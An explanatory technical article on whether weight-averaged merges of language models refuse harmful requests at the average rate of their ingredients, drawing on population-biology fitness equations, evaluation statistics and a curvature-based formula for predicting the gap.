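# Weight averaging and safety: when a merged model fails to behave like the average of its ingredients

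## What is averaged when models are merged, and why compare it with a population

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It involves no further training. A modern language model has billions of parameters, and together with the model's architecture they determine how it responds to any input. The simplest kind of merging is weight averaging, in which a developer takes models with the same architecture and averages the parameter values at each position. The merged model takes no more computation to run than any one of the originals. An ensemble, the older way of pooling models, keeps all of them and averages their outputs, so each extra model adds computation.

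Developers usually merge models to combine skills, such as one model's ability to code and another's ability to follow instructions. But the merged model will also decline some harmful requests and comply with others, at a rate that results from the merging arithmetic and was not set by any training step. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that an equal mix of a cautious model and a permissive one will refuse about as often as the two do on average. Song and Zheng (2026) warn in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that a merged model may show unsafe behaviours that were absent from every model that went into it, and that nobody can test for them exhaustively.

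### Averaging parameters from a shared base

The models that go into a merge, called its ingredients, nearly always descend from one base model. Developers pretrain the base on a very large body of text, then fine-tune copies of it by continuing training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as programming problems or refusals of harmful requests. The common ancestor matters because a parameter's position does not determine what it does. Shuffling the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, produces a network that computes exactly the same function. Two networks trained from scratch therefore tend to have similar features in different places, and averaging them combines unrelated parameters. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning from one base largely preserves the correspondence between parameters, so parameter number 5,000 plays roughly the same role in each ingredient.

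Write θᵢ for the full list of parameters of ingredient i, and λᵢ for its share in the mix, its mixing weight. The merged model then has the parameters

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ = Σλᵢθᵢ

In a true average the mixing weights are non-negative and sum to one. There is a second way to write the same thing. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as a fine-tuned model's parameters minus those of the base it started from, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. It records everything that fine-tuning changed. When the mixing weights sum to one, the portions of the base inside the ingredients add up to exactly one base, and so

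Σλᵢθᵢ = θ₀ + Σλᵢτᵢ

Suppose a toy model has two parameters and its base is at (1, 1). Fine-tuning moves ingredient A to (3, 1) and ingredient B to (1, 2), so their task vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1). An equal mix of A and B is at (2, 1.5), and adding half of each task vector to the base gives the same point. If both mixing weights are one, however, the two formulas give different results. The base plus both task vectors is (3, 2), while A plus B is (4, 3), because it counts the base twice. Neither point is an average of A and B, since neither lies between them.

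Suppose the toy model multiplies its input by the first parameter and the result by the second, as a network with two layers of one unit each would, and that its refusal rate is ten percent times the product of the two parameters. A refuses 30% of harmful requests and B refuses 20%, so their average is 25%. The merged model's parameters have a product of 3, so it refuses 30%. Merging the untouched base at (1, 1) with an ingredient C at (3, 2) gives the same midpoint, (2, 1.5), and therefore the same model, which refuses 30%. But the base refuses 10% and C refuses 60%, so their average is 35%. The same merged model is thus five percentage points above the first pair's average and five below the second's. Real networks don't follow this simple formula, but they do apply one layer's parameters after another's, which is enough to make a merged model's refusal rate differ from the average of its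 ingredients' rates.

### From averaged checkpoints to merged experts

Weight averaging is older than deep learning. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) trace it to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who studied running averages of the successive solutions of an optimisation procedure. Izmailov and colleagues made it work well for neural networks. They kept the training step size high, or cycled it, so that the network kept moving through a region of good solutions, and they averaged checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) collected along the way. The individual checkpoints were near the edge of the region, and their average was closer to its centre. Ten more passes through the ImageNet image dataset with averaging raised a standard image classifier's accuracy by 0.8 points.

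All of those checkpoints came from one training run. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the final weights of separate runs. They fine-tuned one image model 72 times with different training settings and compared two ways of averaging the results. A uniform soup averages every model. A greedy soup starts from the best model and adds the others one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall. On ImageNet, the best single model scored 80.38%, the uniform soup 79.97% and the greedy soup 81.03%. On five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, the uniform soup came first with 51.45%, ahead of the greedy soup at 50.75% and the best single model at 47.83%. A report that a merge works may therefore hold only for the tests used.

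Soups combined models trained for the same task, while task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues posted at the end of 2022 and presented in 2023, combined models trained for different tasks. They added pairs of task vectors from eight image-recognition tasks to a shared base, and the resulting models kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight task vectors in one model, the figure was 91.2%. They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, after which it produced toxic text 57% of the time. Subtracting that task vector from the original model cut its toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This is an early and striking safety result, but it isn't evidence about averages, because subtraction puts the new model on the opposite side of the base from the toxic model, and any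 average of those two would lie between them.

Several popular methods depart from the plain average in other ways:

- TIES: Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trim each task vector to its largest changes, pick for every parameter the direction with the greater total movement, and average only the values that agree with it.
- DARE: the method in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) drops a random share of the fine-tuning changes, even 90% of them, and scales up the rest to compensate.
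- SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, travels from one model to another along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the parameter vector from shrinking on the way.

A safety result for a TIES merge mixes the effects of averaging with those of trimming and voting. SLERP can give nearly the same result as plain averaging. If two models were lightly fine-tuned from the same base, their weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, so the arc between them is almost straight.

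By 2025 and 2026 merging had become an ordinary step in building large language models. One use is still to average checkpoints from a single run. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes merges over sliding windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or piece of a word). During the main phase of pretraining, the best of the three beat the corresponding unmerged checkpoint by two to four points across twelve benchmarks, though picking the best of three slightly overstates the benefit of merging. The base model that NVIDIA took forward to alignment was also such a merge. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a base model that is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, with more weight on the later ones. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains in German from trying several such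 averages, but its developers kept an unmerged checkpoint as their main base model.

Merges of this kind join near-copies, and the two in the NVIDIA and A.X K2 reports came before the main training in how to handle harmful requests. Safety is a greater concern when developers merge experts, which are models they have deliberately trained to differ. *Command A* (2025), the report on a business-oriented model from the company Cohere, gives the fullest account of this. Separate teams trained experts, including a safety expert, from a common instruction-following model. Cohere merged them by plain weighted averaging, once after supervised fine-tuning and again after training on preferences between answers. Staff searched for the mixing weights by hand, guided by some 500 evaluation metrics; other developers use evolutionary search. Raising an expert's weight usually improved the model in that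 expert's domain. But the weights must sum to one, so every increase takes weight from other experts, which can include the safety expert, and Cohere found the resulting losses "much less predictable".

Cohere also tried SLERP and task vectors and saw no significant gain over plain averaging. Others have chosen SLERP. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) started three reinforcement-learning runs from one fine-tuned checkpoint, one per domain, because long training in a single domain had damaged general performance. It then merged the three resulting models with SLERP in two stages.

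### Which behaviours count as safety-relevant

Refusal is the most familiar of these behaviours. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declined everything would score perfectly, so over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, must be measured too. *Command A* describes balancing the two in training. Cohere added harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and structure, so that the model would not learn to refuse just because a prompt contains a suspicious word. Other behaviours include toxicity, the production of abusive or hateful text, and sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

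Most published safety results for merged models are about how often a model refuses or answers harmful requests, so they may not hold for safety in general. A merge could match its ingredients' average for refusal and be far from it for over-refusal, because each score depends on the parameters in its own way. Cohere also trained its model further after the last merge, a step it calls polishing, and credits that step with the biggest effect on how safely and helpfully the model responds. The refusal rate of a finished product may therefore have little to do with the averaging.

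### The same question in a varied population

Population biologists face a similar problem. In their models, a strategy is a heritable trait that affects how well its carriers do, and it need not involve planning. Examples include body size and, in some models of cancer, a tumour cell's resistance to therapy. Fitness is the growth rate of the individuals that carry a given strategy. The mean strategy is the average of all the strategies in the population, each weighted by the share of individuals that carry it.

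Tracking every strategy separately takes one equation per strategy. A 2005 textbook by Vincent and Brown reduces these to two, one for the population's size and one for its mean strategy, by assuming that the whole population grows at the rate an individual with the mean strategy would have. Karev (2023), in *On the scope of applicability of the models of Darwinian dynamics*, objects that the population grows at the average of its members' fitnesses, which generally differs from the fitness of the mean strategy. The two are always equal only when fitness is a linear function of the strategy. In Karev's smallest example, half of the population has strategy 1, half has strategy 2, and fitness is the square of the strategy. The members' fitnesses are 1 and 4, so the average is 2.5. The mean strategy is 1.5, which has a fitness of 2.25, so Vincent and Brown's method would underestimate this population's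 growth rate by a tenth.

The translation to merging is direct. An ingredient's parameters take the place of a strategy, the mixing weights take the place of population shares, and the merged model is the individual that carries the mean strategy. A behaviour score such as the refusal rate, written f, stands in for fitness. Both fields are then asking whether the function of the average equals the average of the function:

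f(Σλᵢθᵢ) = Σλᵢ f(θᵢ) ?

Biologists and people who merge models are interested in different sides of this comparison, though. A biologist wants to know the right-hand side, because the varied population exists and its average member may not, and uses the left-hand side as a convenient approximation. Someone merging models wants to know the left-hand side, because people will use the merged model, which is the average member, and not the ingredients. The ingredients' average score is at best a forecast of the merged model's score.

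Wortsman and colleagues took pairs of fine-tuned models and subtracted the average of the two accuracies from the accuracy of the averaged model. They called the result the interpolation advantage. The same subtraction with refusal rates shows how much more or less often a merged model refuses than its ingredients do on average. Higher accuracy is better, but whether a higher refusal rate is better depends on which requests the model has started to decline.

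## Deciding what "the average of the ingredients" means

Anyone subtracting an average from a merged model's refusal rate must first decide which average they mean. "The average of the ingredients" could mean a calculated number, a system that picks an ingredient at random for each request, an ensemble, or the merged model itself, which is the only one of the four with averaged parameters.

B(θ) is the behaviour score of a model with parameters θ, such as its refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts. It takes the place of f in the comparison with fitness. The ingredient average, ΣλᵢB(θᵢ), is calculated from the ingredients' scores. If one ingredient refuses 90% of harmful requests and another refuses 40%, their average under equal mixing weights is 65%, whether or not any model refuses at that rate.

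### Random mixtures, ensembles and merged models

A system that keeps both ingredients and picks one at random to handle each request, choosing ingredient i with probability λᵢ, would score 65% on average. Learning theorists call this a Gibbs classifier, and *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018) gives its expected loss as the weighted mean of its members' losses. Likewise, ingredient i handles a share λᵢ of the requests and refuses at its own rate B(θᵢ), so the expected refusal rate is ΣλᵢB(θᵢ).

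This works only if the draw ignores the content of the request. A router, which picks a model to suit each prompt, can do better or worse than the average. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PaSM*, used a blind draw to find out why routers did badly at choosing among merges of a single pair of models. The blind draw chose each merge as often as the router had, but ignored the prompt. For all six kinds of router they tested, the blind draw scored below the best fixed merge, by more than any gain the router got from reading the prompt.

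The score must also be measured on single requests. Suppose ingredient A refuses everything and B refuses nothing, and an attacker sends the same request ten times. The attacker always fails against A and always succeeds against B, so the average success rate is 50%. Against the random mixture, the attacker succeeds if at least one of the ten draws is B, which happens 99.9% of the time. Conversations cause a similar problem. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes a chat system that draws a new model at every turn, so each reply depends on earlier replies that other models wrote.

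At each token, an ensemble of language models usually averages the ingredients' next-token probabilities with weights λᵢ and samples from the result. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the same as drawing a model at random again for each token. This differs from the random mixture because redrawing in the middle of an answer changes the outcome.

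Suppose that A begins every reply to a harmful request with "I" and then refuses, while B begins with "Sure" and complies. An equal ensemble begins with "I" half of the time. B would never have started that way, but it still assigns probabilities to the next word, say 60% to "can't" and 40% to "would". A always continues with "can't", so the ensemble refuses in 80% of the replies that begin with "I". If every reply that begins with "Sure" complies, the ensemble refuses 40% of the time overall, while the random mixture refuses 50% of the time. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes token-by-token averaging as a biased approximation of an ensemble over whole answers.

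Voting can differ much more from the average. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes an extreme case in which slightly more than half of the voters are right on every input. The majority is then always right, even though a randomly chosen voter is right only about half the time.

Merging combines the ingredients' weights before any of them produces an output, so nobody can work out the merged model's refusal rate from theirs. The merged model can come close to the ensemble when the ingredients' weights are close to one another, but the two aren't interchangeable. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) combined ten experts, each a small set of parameters added to the same base model, and tested the results on 256 language tasks. Uniform merging did significantly worse than uniform ensembling. The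 researchers had separately averaged the two matrices that make up each expert's changes to the base model, which is not quite the same as averaging the changes, but averaging the changes themselves gave similar results.

### Defining the gap

The gap is the merged model's score minus the ingredient average:

gap = B(θ(λ)) − ΣλᵢB(θᵢ)

The random mixture has the same expected score as the ingredient average, so the gap on a refusal test is also the change in refusals a developer should expect from replacing the random mixture with the merged model.

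Research on how trained networks connect to one another uses a similar measure, the loss barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) defines it as the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two networks, relative to the average of their losses weighted by position on the line. This is the largest gap over all mixing weights, with loss as the score. *BUMP* (2026) uses the half-and-half average instead, for pairs of networks with about the same loss. That average can mislead for safety scores, because the ingredients' scores may differ widely. If a developer mixes a model that refuses 90% of requests with one that refuses 10%, in the proportion nine to one, and the result refuses 80%, the weighted average is 82% and the gap is −2 points. Measured from the half-and-half average of 50%, the gap would be +30 points.

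### Comparing prompt by prompt

Two models might refuse opposite halves of a set of harmful prompts, which gives an average refusal rate of 50%. A merged model could refuse all of the prompts, none of them or half, so its gap from the average could be +50, −50 or zero percentage points. Even with a gap of zero, the merged model might behave exactly like the first ingredient and have lost all of the second's refusals.

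Comparing the models prompt by prompt reveals this. For each prompt, the evaluator records whether the merged model refused (1 or 0) and subtracts the weighted average of the ingredients' results on the same prompt. The mean of these differences is the gap, and their spread shows how much they cancelled out. Sorting the prompts by what the ingredients did also helps. When the ingredients disagreed, the merged model's result necessarily matches one of them. If the merged model answers a prompt that both ingredients refused, that is a failure neither ingredient showed.

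At least in mathematics, a merged model sometimes fails where both of its sources succeed, or succeeds where both fail. *Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports a few such exceptions, though the merged model usually matches its sources when both are right or both are wrong. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (2026) gives counts for 1,319 school maths problems. The merged model solved 1,134, one of the specialists in the merge solved 1,061, and the base model solved 1,034. The merged model solved 58 problems that both the specialist and the base missed, and missed 18 that both solved. In a refusal test, the first answers to read would be those where the merged model fails but both of the other models pass.

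The most extensive evidence on hidden changes comes from compressed models, which developers shrink to make them cheaper to run. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong when a model is compressed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Merging may change more or fewer answers than compression does, but overall accuracy can hide the changes in the same way.

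However, some disagreement between models is only noise. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines a benchmark on which an AI judge compares two models' answers to each prompt. Replacing the judge moved the total by 0.18 points and changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, but repeat runs with the same judge also changed the outcome on 21.2%. A null test, such as the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), measures noise by comparing two samples from the same model. If a merged model disagrees with itself on 10% of prompts, a 12% disagreement with an ingredient is little evidence that the two behave differently.

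### The mean, the worst ingredient and the safest

If two ingredients refuse 95% and 35% of harmful requests and their equal-weight merge refuses 70%, the merge's refusal rate is five points above the ingredient average, 35 above the less safe ingredient and 25 below the safer one. Which comparison matters depends on the claim being made.

For a test of linearity, the right baseline is the mean of the ingredients' scores, because any gap beyond the noise is evidence of curvature. The best and worst ingredients' scores are unsuitable baselines, since even a perfectly linear score would differ from both.

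Developers who say that merging preserves safety, as *SafeMERGE* (2025) does of its layer-by-layer method, should compare the merged model with the safe model they started from. A merged model can beat the average of its ingredients and still lose a quarter of the safe model's refusals. If different ingredients are safest on different kinds of request, developers should compare the merged model with the safest ingredient for each kind. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for skills, by measuring what a merged model loses relative to the parent that specialises in each task.

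A release decision depends on what people would use otherwise. If the merged model is to replace the safest ingredient, that ingredient is the comparison. If the worst ingredient is already public, the merged model's developers may argue that anything at least as safe adds no risk. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) makes this argument about merging instruction-tuned models back towards their public base models. It calls the base the "Safety Floor" and says that any such merge is inherently at least as safe. Its test results are reassuring, as toxicity scores fell with a larger share of the base and then levelled off near the base's score, while hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. But "inherently" is too strong, because averaging parameters can produce a score outside the range of the ingredients' scores, as in the merge of opposite halves that refuses nothing. A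 merged model that follows instructions better than the base could also do more damage at the same refusal rate.

### How large a gap has to be

A refusal rate measured on a few hundred prompts is an estimate that would differ slightly with another few hundred. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a yes-or-no score as √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. For a refusal rate of 75% on 400 prompts, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.2 points either way.

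The gap between the merged model's refusal rate and the average of its ingredients' rates combines the sampling error of every rate involved. If the merged model and two equally weighted ingredients each refuse about 75% of prompts, and each is tested on a separate set of 400, the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

Testing all the models on the same prompts takes no extra work and makes the estimate of the gap much more precise. Some prompts are easy for every model to refuse, and a paired comparison removes this shared variation by using the difference on each prompt. Suppose all three models agree on 80% of the 400 prompts, and on the rest the ingredients disagree and the merged model matches each about equally often. The difference between the merged model and the ingredients' average is then zero on 320 prompts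 and plus or minus one half on 80. The standard error of the gap falls to 1.1 points, so a gap of five points is easy to detect.

Repeated sampling reduces another source of error, the randomness in each model's answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, at various temperatures (the temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received different verdicts on different runs. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces this noise, but each extra answer helps less. In an example of Miller's, in which the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but even unlimited answers would remove only two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises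 of LLM Evals*, tested the two methods separately and together. On a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest reliably detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points with neither method, eight with either one, and two to four with both.

Setting the temperature to zero instead would make a model nearly always give the same answer, but Miller advises against this unless the purpose is to study the model at that setting. It can also create a false gap between the merged model and the average of its ingredients. For example, suppose the ingredients refuse a prompt with probabilities of 90% and 30%, and the merged model refuses it with exactly their average, 60%. If the first token decides whether a model refuses, temperature zero rounds probabilities above one half up to 1 and those below it down to 0. The ingredients then score 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while the merged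 model scores 1, so rounding alone produces a gap of 0.5.

A test with 100 requests in four wordings each also provides less information than one with 400 independent prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error.

Showing that there is no gap takes more data than finding a large one. A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing, before the test, the largest difference that would still count as "the same", and then checking that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses a margin of two points, which it considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. If the true gap in the paired example above is zero, Singh's planning formula gives about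 770 prompts for an 80% chance of confirming that the gap is within two points, and about 3,100 for one point. A claim that merging preserves safety needs only the lower side of this test, which checks that the merged model's refusal rate is not below the safest ingredient's by more than the margin, since a higher rate is allowed.

### Adding an over-refusal test

A positive gap on harmful prompts can come from better judgement or from a general readiness to refuse, and distinguishing the two requires testing on harmless prompts as well. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, that contain harmless requests with risky-sounding wording. Even without merging, a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably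 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several merges of the same two small models refused harmful and harmless prompts. The plain average refused 81.1% of adversarial harmful prompts and 19.0% of harmless ones. A merge that combined DARE with TIES refused 85.3% of the harmful prompts and 27.1% of the harmless ones. It looks safer if only harmful prompts are counted, but its gain of about four points there came with an increase of about eight points in refusals of harmless prompts.

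## Predicting the gap from curvature and spread

A developer can roughly estimate the gap before running a refusal test on the merged model, because it depends on how far apart the ingredients are and how sharply the behaviour score curves between them. Population biologists use the same rule for fitness, but one published version of their equations contains an error, so this section explains the biology first.

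### Growth in a varied population

Vincent and Brown's textbook describes a population with two equations. Let x be the population's size, u its mean strategy, σ² the variance of strategies among its members (the spread), and G(v) the fitness of an individual with strategy v. Then

dx/dt = x G(u)

du/dt = σ² G′(u)

Karev disputes the assumption in the first equation. In the second, the mean strategy moves toward higher fitness, and it moves faster when the slope G′ is steeper or the spread is larger. If every member has the same strategy, selection has no differences to act on, so the mean doesn't change.

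Biologists still use both equations. *Hyper Diversity, Species Richness, and Community Structure in ESS and Non-ESS Communities* applies them to groups of species and replaces σ² with a coefficient that sets how fast each species climbs the fitness curve. *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes* applies them to tumours that evolve resistance to treatment, and sets the coefficient to 0.35 for highly evolvable tumours and 0.2 for less evolvable ones.

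The total really grows at x E[G(v)], where E stands for the average over all members. In Karev's example of strategies 1 and 2 in equal numbers, with fitness v², E[G(v)] is 5/2 and G(u) is 9/4. To find the difference in general, expand the fitness curve around the mean strategy:

G(v) = G(u) + G′(u)(v − u) + ½G″(u)(v − u)² + …

Now average both sides over the population. The slope term disappears, because deviations above and below the mean cancel. The squared deviations average to σ², by definition. That leaves

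E[G(v)] − G(u) ≈ ½σ²G″(u)

In the example both strategies are half a unit from the mean, so the spread is 1/4. The second derivative of v² is 2, and half of 1/4 times 2 is 1/4, which is the difference between 5/2 and 9/4. The formula is exact here only because all derivatives of v² beyond the second are zero. Karev also considers fitness that falls exponentially with the strategy. If G(v) = e⁻ᵛ and equal numbers have strategies 0 and 2, the true average fitness is 0.568 and the fitness of the mean strategy is 0.368. Adding the correction gives 0.552, which removes more than 90% of the error.

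The sign of the difference depends on which way the curve bends. If it bends upward, as v² does, a varied population grows faster than its average member would. Near a peak, the curve bends downward and variety slows growth. *Reducing phenotype-structured partial differential equations models of cancer evolution* (Villa, Maini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fitness a − b(v − X)², which peaks at the strategy X. A varied population then grows bσ² more slowly than its mean strategy would, as the formula predicts for a second derivative of −2b.

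No other function of the mean strategy can repair the first equation. Such a function would have to be right for a population whose members are all alike, which forces it to equal G. But Karev points out that G fails as soon as the members differ, unless it is linear. Two populations with the same mean can have different spreads, and so grow at different rates. Similarly, in the two-parameter toy model, one merged model was the midpoint of two different pairs of ingredients, one with an average refusal rate of 25% and the other with an average of 35%.

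When the spread is small, Vincent and Brown's approximation is reasonable for many purposes. The term it neglects, ½σ²G″, is usually small compared with G(u), so a forecast of the growth rate is nearly right. The approximation doesn't help someone merging models, because the gap they want to predict is the neglected term.

### How the mean strategy moves

The second equation concerns a different quantity, and curvature affects it differently. The starting point is the Price equation, a general rule about selection, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) uses in this form:

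w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a trait, w is an individual's fitness, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so it is positive when fitter individuals tend to have more of the trait. Frank and Godsoe (2020) explain in *The generalized Price equation* that the first term covers changes in how common each type is, and the second covers changes in the trait's own values, such as changes between parent and offspring. In Karev's model offspring inherit their strategy unchanged, so the second term is zero.

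The version for continuous time takes only a few steps. Let pⱼ be the share of the population with strategy vⱼ. The group grows at the rate G(vⱼ) and the population at E[G(v)], so the group's share changes at pⱼ(G(vⱼ) − E[G(v)]). Multiplying by vⱼ and adding over all strategies gives the motion of the mean:

du/dt = E[vG(v)] − E[v]E[G(v)] = Cov(v, G)

Vincent and Brown's derivation subtracts G(u) instead of the average fitness, and Karev notes that the shares then no longer sum to one. In his example, their sum would be growing by 0.25 per unit of time.

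Substituting the expansion of G into the covariance gives

Cov(v, G) ≈ σ²G′ + ½μ₃G″ + ⅙μ₄G‴

with every derivative taken at the mean strategy. The third central moment μ₃ is the average of (v − u)³. It measures skew, and it is zero when strategies lie symmetrically around the mean. The fourth central moment μ₄ is the average of (v − u)⁴. Curvature, G″, appears only in the term with μ₃, so it can shift the mean strategy only if the population is skewed.

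Karev gives a different second-order result, σ²G′ − ½σ²G″, which does not follow from his own exact formula because he makes two errors. When he expands G(vⱼ) − E[G(v)], he keeps the curvature term from the average, −½σ²G″, but drops the matching term for the individual strategy, ½G″(vⱼ − u)². When he then multiplies by vⱼ and averages, −½σ²G″ should become −½uσ²G″, but he omits the factor u. With both errors corrected, the individual terms contribute ½G″(μ₃ + uσ²). The parts containing u cancel, leaving ½μ₃G″.

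The printed term is visibly wrong even without the algebra. If the strategy is a body length in centimetres, σ²G′ is in centimetres per unit of time, while σ²G″ has no centimetres in it, so the two can't be added. The printed term would also make a population spread evenly around a symmetric fitness peak drift to one side, although nothing distinguishes that side from the other.

The table shows how fast the mean strategy rises in the example with fitness v², for three sets of shares.

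| Shares of strategies 1 and 2 | Exact covariance | Vincent and Brown: σ²G′ | Karev: σ²G′ − ½σ²G″ | With skew: σ²G′ + ½μ₃G″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.384 | 0.224 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.576 | 0.416 | 0.48 |

With equal shares, Vincent and Brown's second equation is exact. For a symmetric population, 2σ²u equals the covariance. Karev sets 2σ²u to twice the covariance, and so concludes, using this same fitness function as a counterexample, that the equation moves the mean twice as fast as it should. With unequal shares, the equation is off by 0.096 in one direction or the other, and the skew term accounts for all of the difference.

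The corrected expansion agrees with earlier work. *A simple mathematical model of gradual Darwinian evolution* (Biktashev, 2011) derives the motion of the mean with the same three terms, plus one for mutations that favour a direction. Villa and colleagues give equations for a bell-shaped population with quadratic fitness, in which curvature changes the growth rate but does not move the mean. But *The relationship between sexual dimorphism and intersex correlation* reports that when a trait depends on mutations with large effects, accurate prediction of its mean requires the third central moments, which measure skew.

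Karev has a stronger case against models that hold the spread constant. With equal numbers at strategies 1 and 2 and fitness v², the initial spread is 0.25. If the spread stayed at 0.25, Vincent and Brown's second equation would move the mean strategy from 1.5 to 2.47 in one unit of time, above the highest strategy in the population. The true mean reaches 1.95 and the spread falls to 0.05, because by then nearly everyone has strategy 2. Starting with a small, symmetric spread doesn't make the assumption safe either. Karev gives an example with linear fitness in which the spread of a symmetric distribution grows without limit in a finite time, however narrow it starts.

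Some biologists therefore track the spread as well as the mean, as Nordbotten, Bokma and colleagues (2020) do in *The dynamics of trait variance in multi-species communities*. Villa and colleagues did the same for a model of cancer treatment. A simulated tumour with no variety stayed under control for at least 800 days, while two versions that allowed variety escaped treatment within 28 days. This is weak evidence of how much variety matters, because both versions that allowed it contain errors. One version's equation for the mean includes a stray −½uσ²G″, the term that should have cancelled in Karev's derivation. The other sets the average cube of the resistance trait to zero, but the trait is never negative, so this is possible only if every cell has none of it.

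We need only the result about growth for a merge with fixed ingredients and fixed mixing weights, because nothing reproduces and the mean doesn't move. The covariance rule matters if someone keeps raising the mixing weights of ingredients that score well.

### The same formula for parameters

A model has billions of parameters where the biological example had one strategy, so the slope becomes a list of numbers and the curvature becomes a table. Write θ̄ for the merged model's parameters and dᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ for the displacement of ingredient i from them. The gradient g lists the slope of the behaviour score B in each parameter. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, and its entry for parameters j and k tells how quickly the slope in j changes as k changes. Both are evaluated at the merged model. Then

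B(θᵢ) ≈ B(θ̄) + gᵀdᵢ + ½dᵢᵀHdᵢ

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that gᵀdᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Averaging over the ingredients with their mixing weights removes the slope term, as it did for strategies, because the displacements average to zero. Subtracting the ingredient average from the merged model's score gives

gap ≈ −½ tr(HΣ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the ingredients' parameters, not a summation sign. Its entry for parameters j and k is the average product of the ingredients' displacements in j and k, weighted by the mixing weights. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) equals the sum of every second derivative times the matching covariance. The minus sign appears because the gap is the merged score minus the average score, while Karev's difference is the average fitness minus the fitness of the mean.

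For two ingredients in equal parts, let δ = θ₁ − θ₂ be the difference between their parameters. Each is then half of δ away from the merged model, and the formula becomes

gap ≈ −⅛ δᵀHδ

With unequal mixing weights λ and 1 − λ, the factor ⅛ becomes ½λ(1 − λ). With more than two ingredients, the predicted gap is a sum over all pairs, each weighted in proportion to the product of its two mixing weights.

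The toy model is a good check. Its refusal rate is ten percent times the product of its two parameters. The rate is linear in each parameter, so the diagonal entries of H are zero, and the other two entries are ten percentage points each. Ingredients A at (3, 1) and B at (1, 2) differ by δ = (2, −1), so δᵀHδ is −40 points and the gap is +5. Ingredient C at (3, 2) and the base at (1, 1) differ by δ = (2, 1), so δᵀHδ is +40 points and the gap is −5. Both gaps match the direct calculation.

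Both pairs have the same merged model, and therefore the same Hessian, and their ingredients are the same distance apart. The pairs differ only in the direction of that separation. A has the larger first parameter and the smaller second one, while C has more of both than the base. The merge falls below the average when parameters that multiply each other rise together across the ingredients, and above it when one rises as the other falls. The distance between ingredients can therefore indicate how large the gap might be, but not its sign.

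H is too large to write out for a large language model, since it has a row and a column for every parameter. But two ingredients require only δᵀHδ, the second derivative of the score along the straight line between them. Three ingredients differ only within a plane, and n ingredients within at most n − 1 dimensions.

The score also has to be smooth. If an evaluator counts one answer per prompt at temperature zero, a small change in the parameters usually flips no answers, so the measured rate changes in steps and its second derivative is zero or undefined. The probability of refusing, averaged over prompts, is the right score for the formula because it changes gradually.

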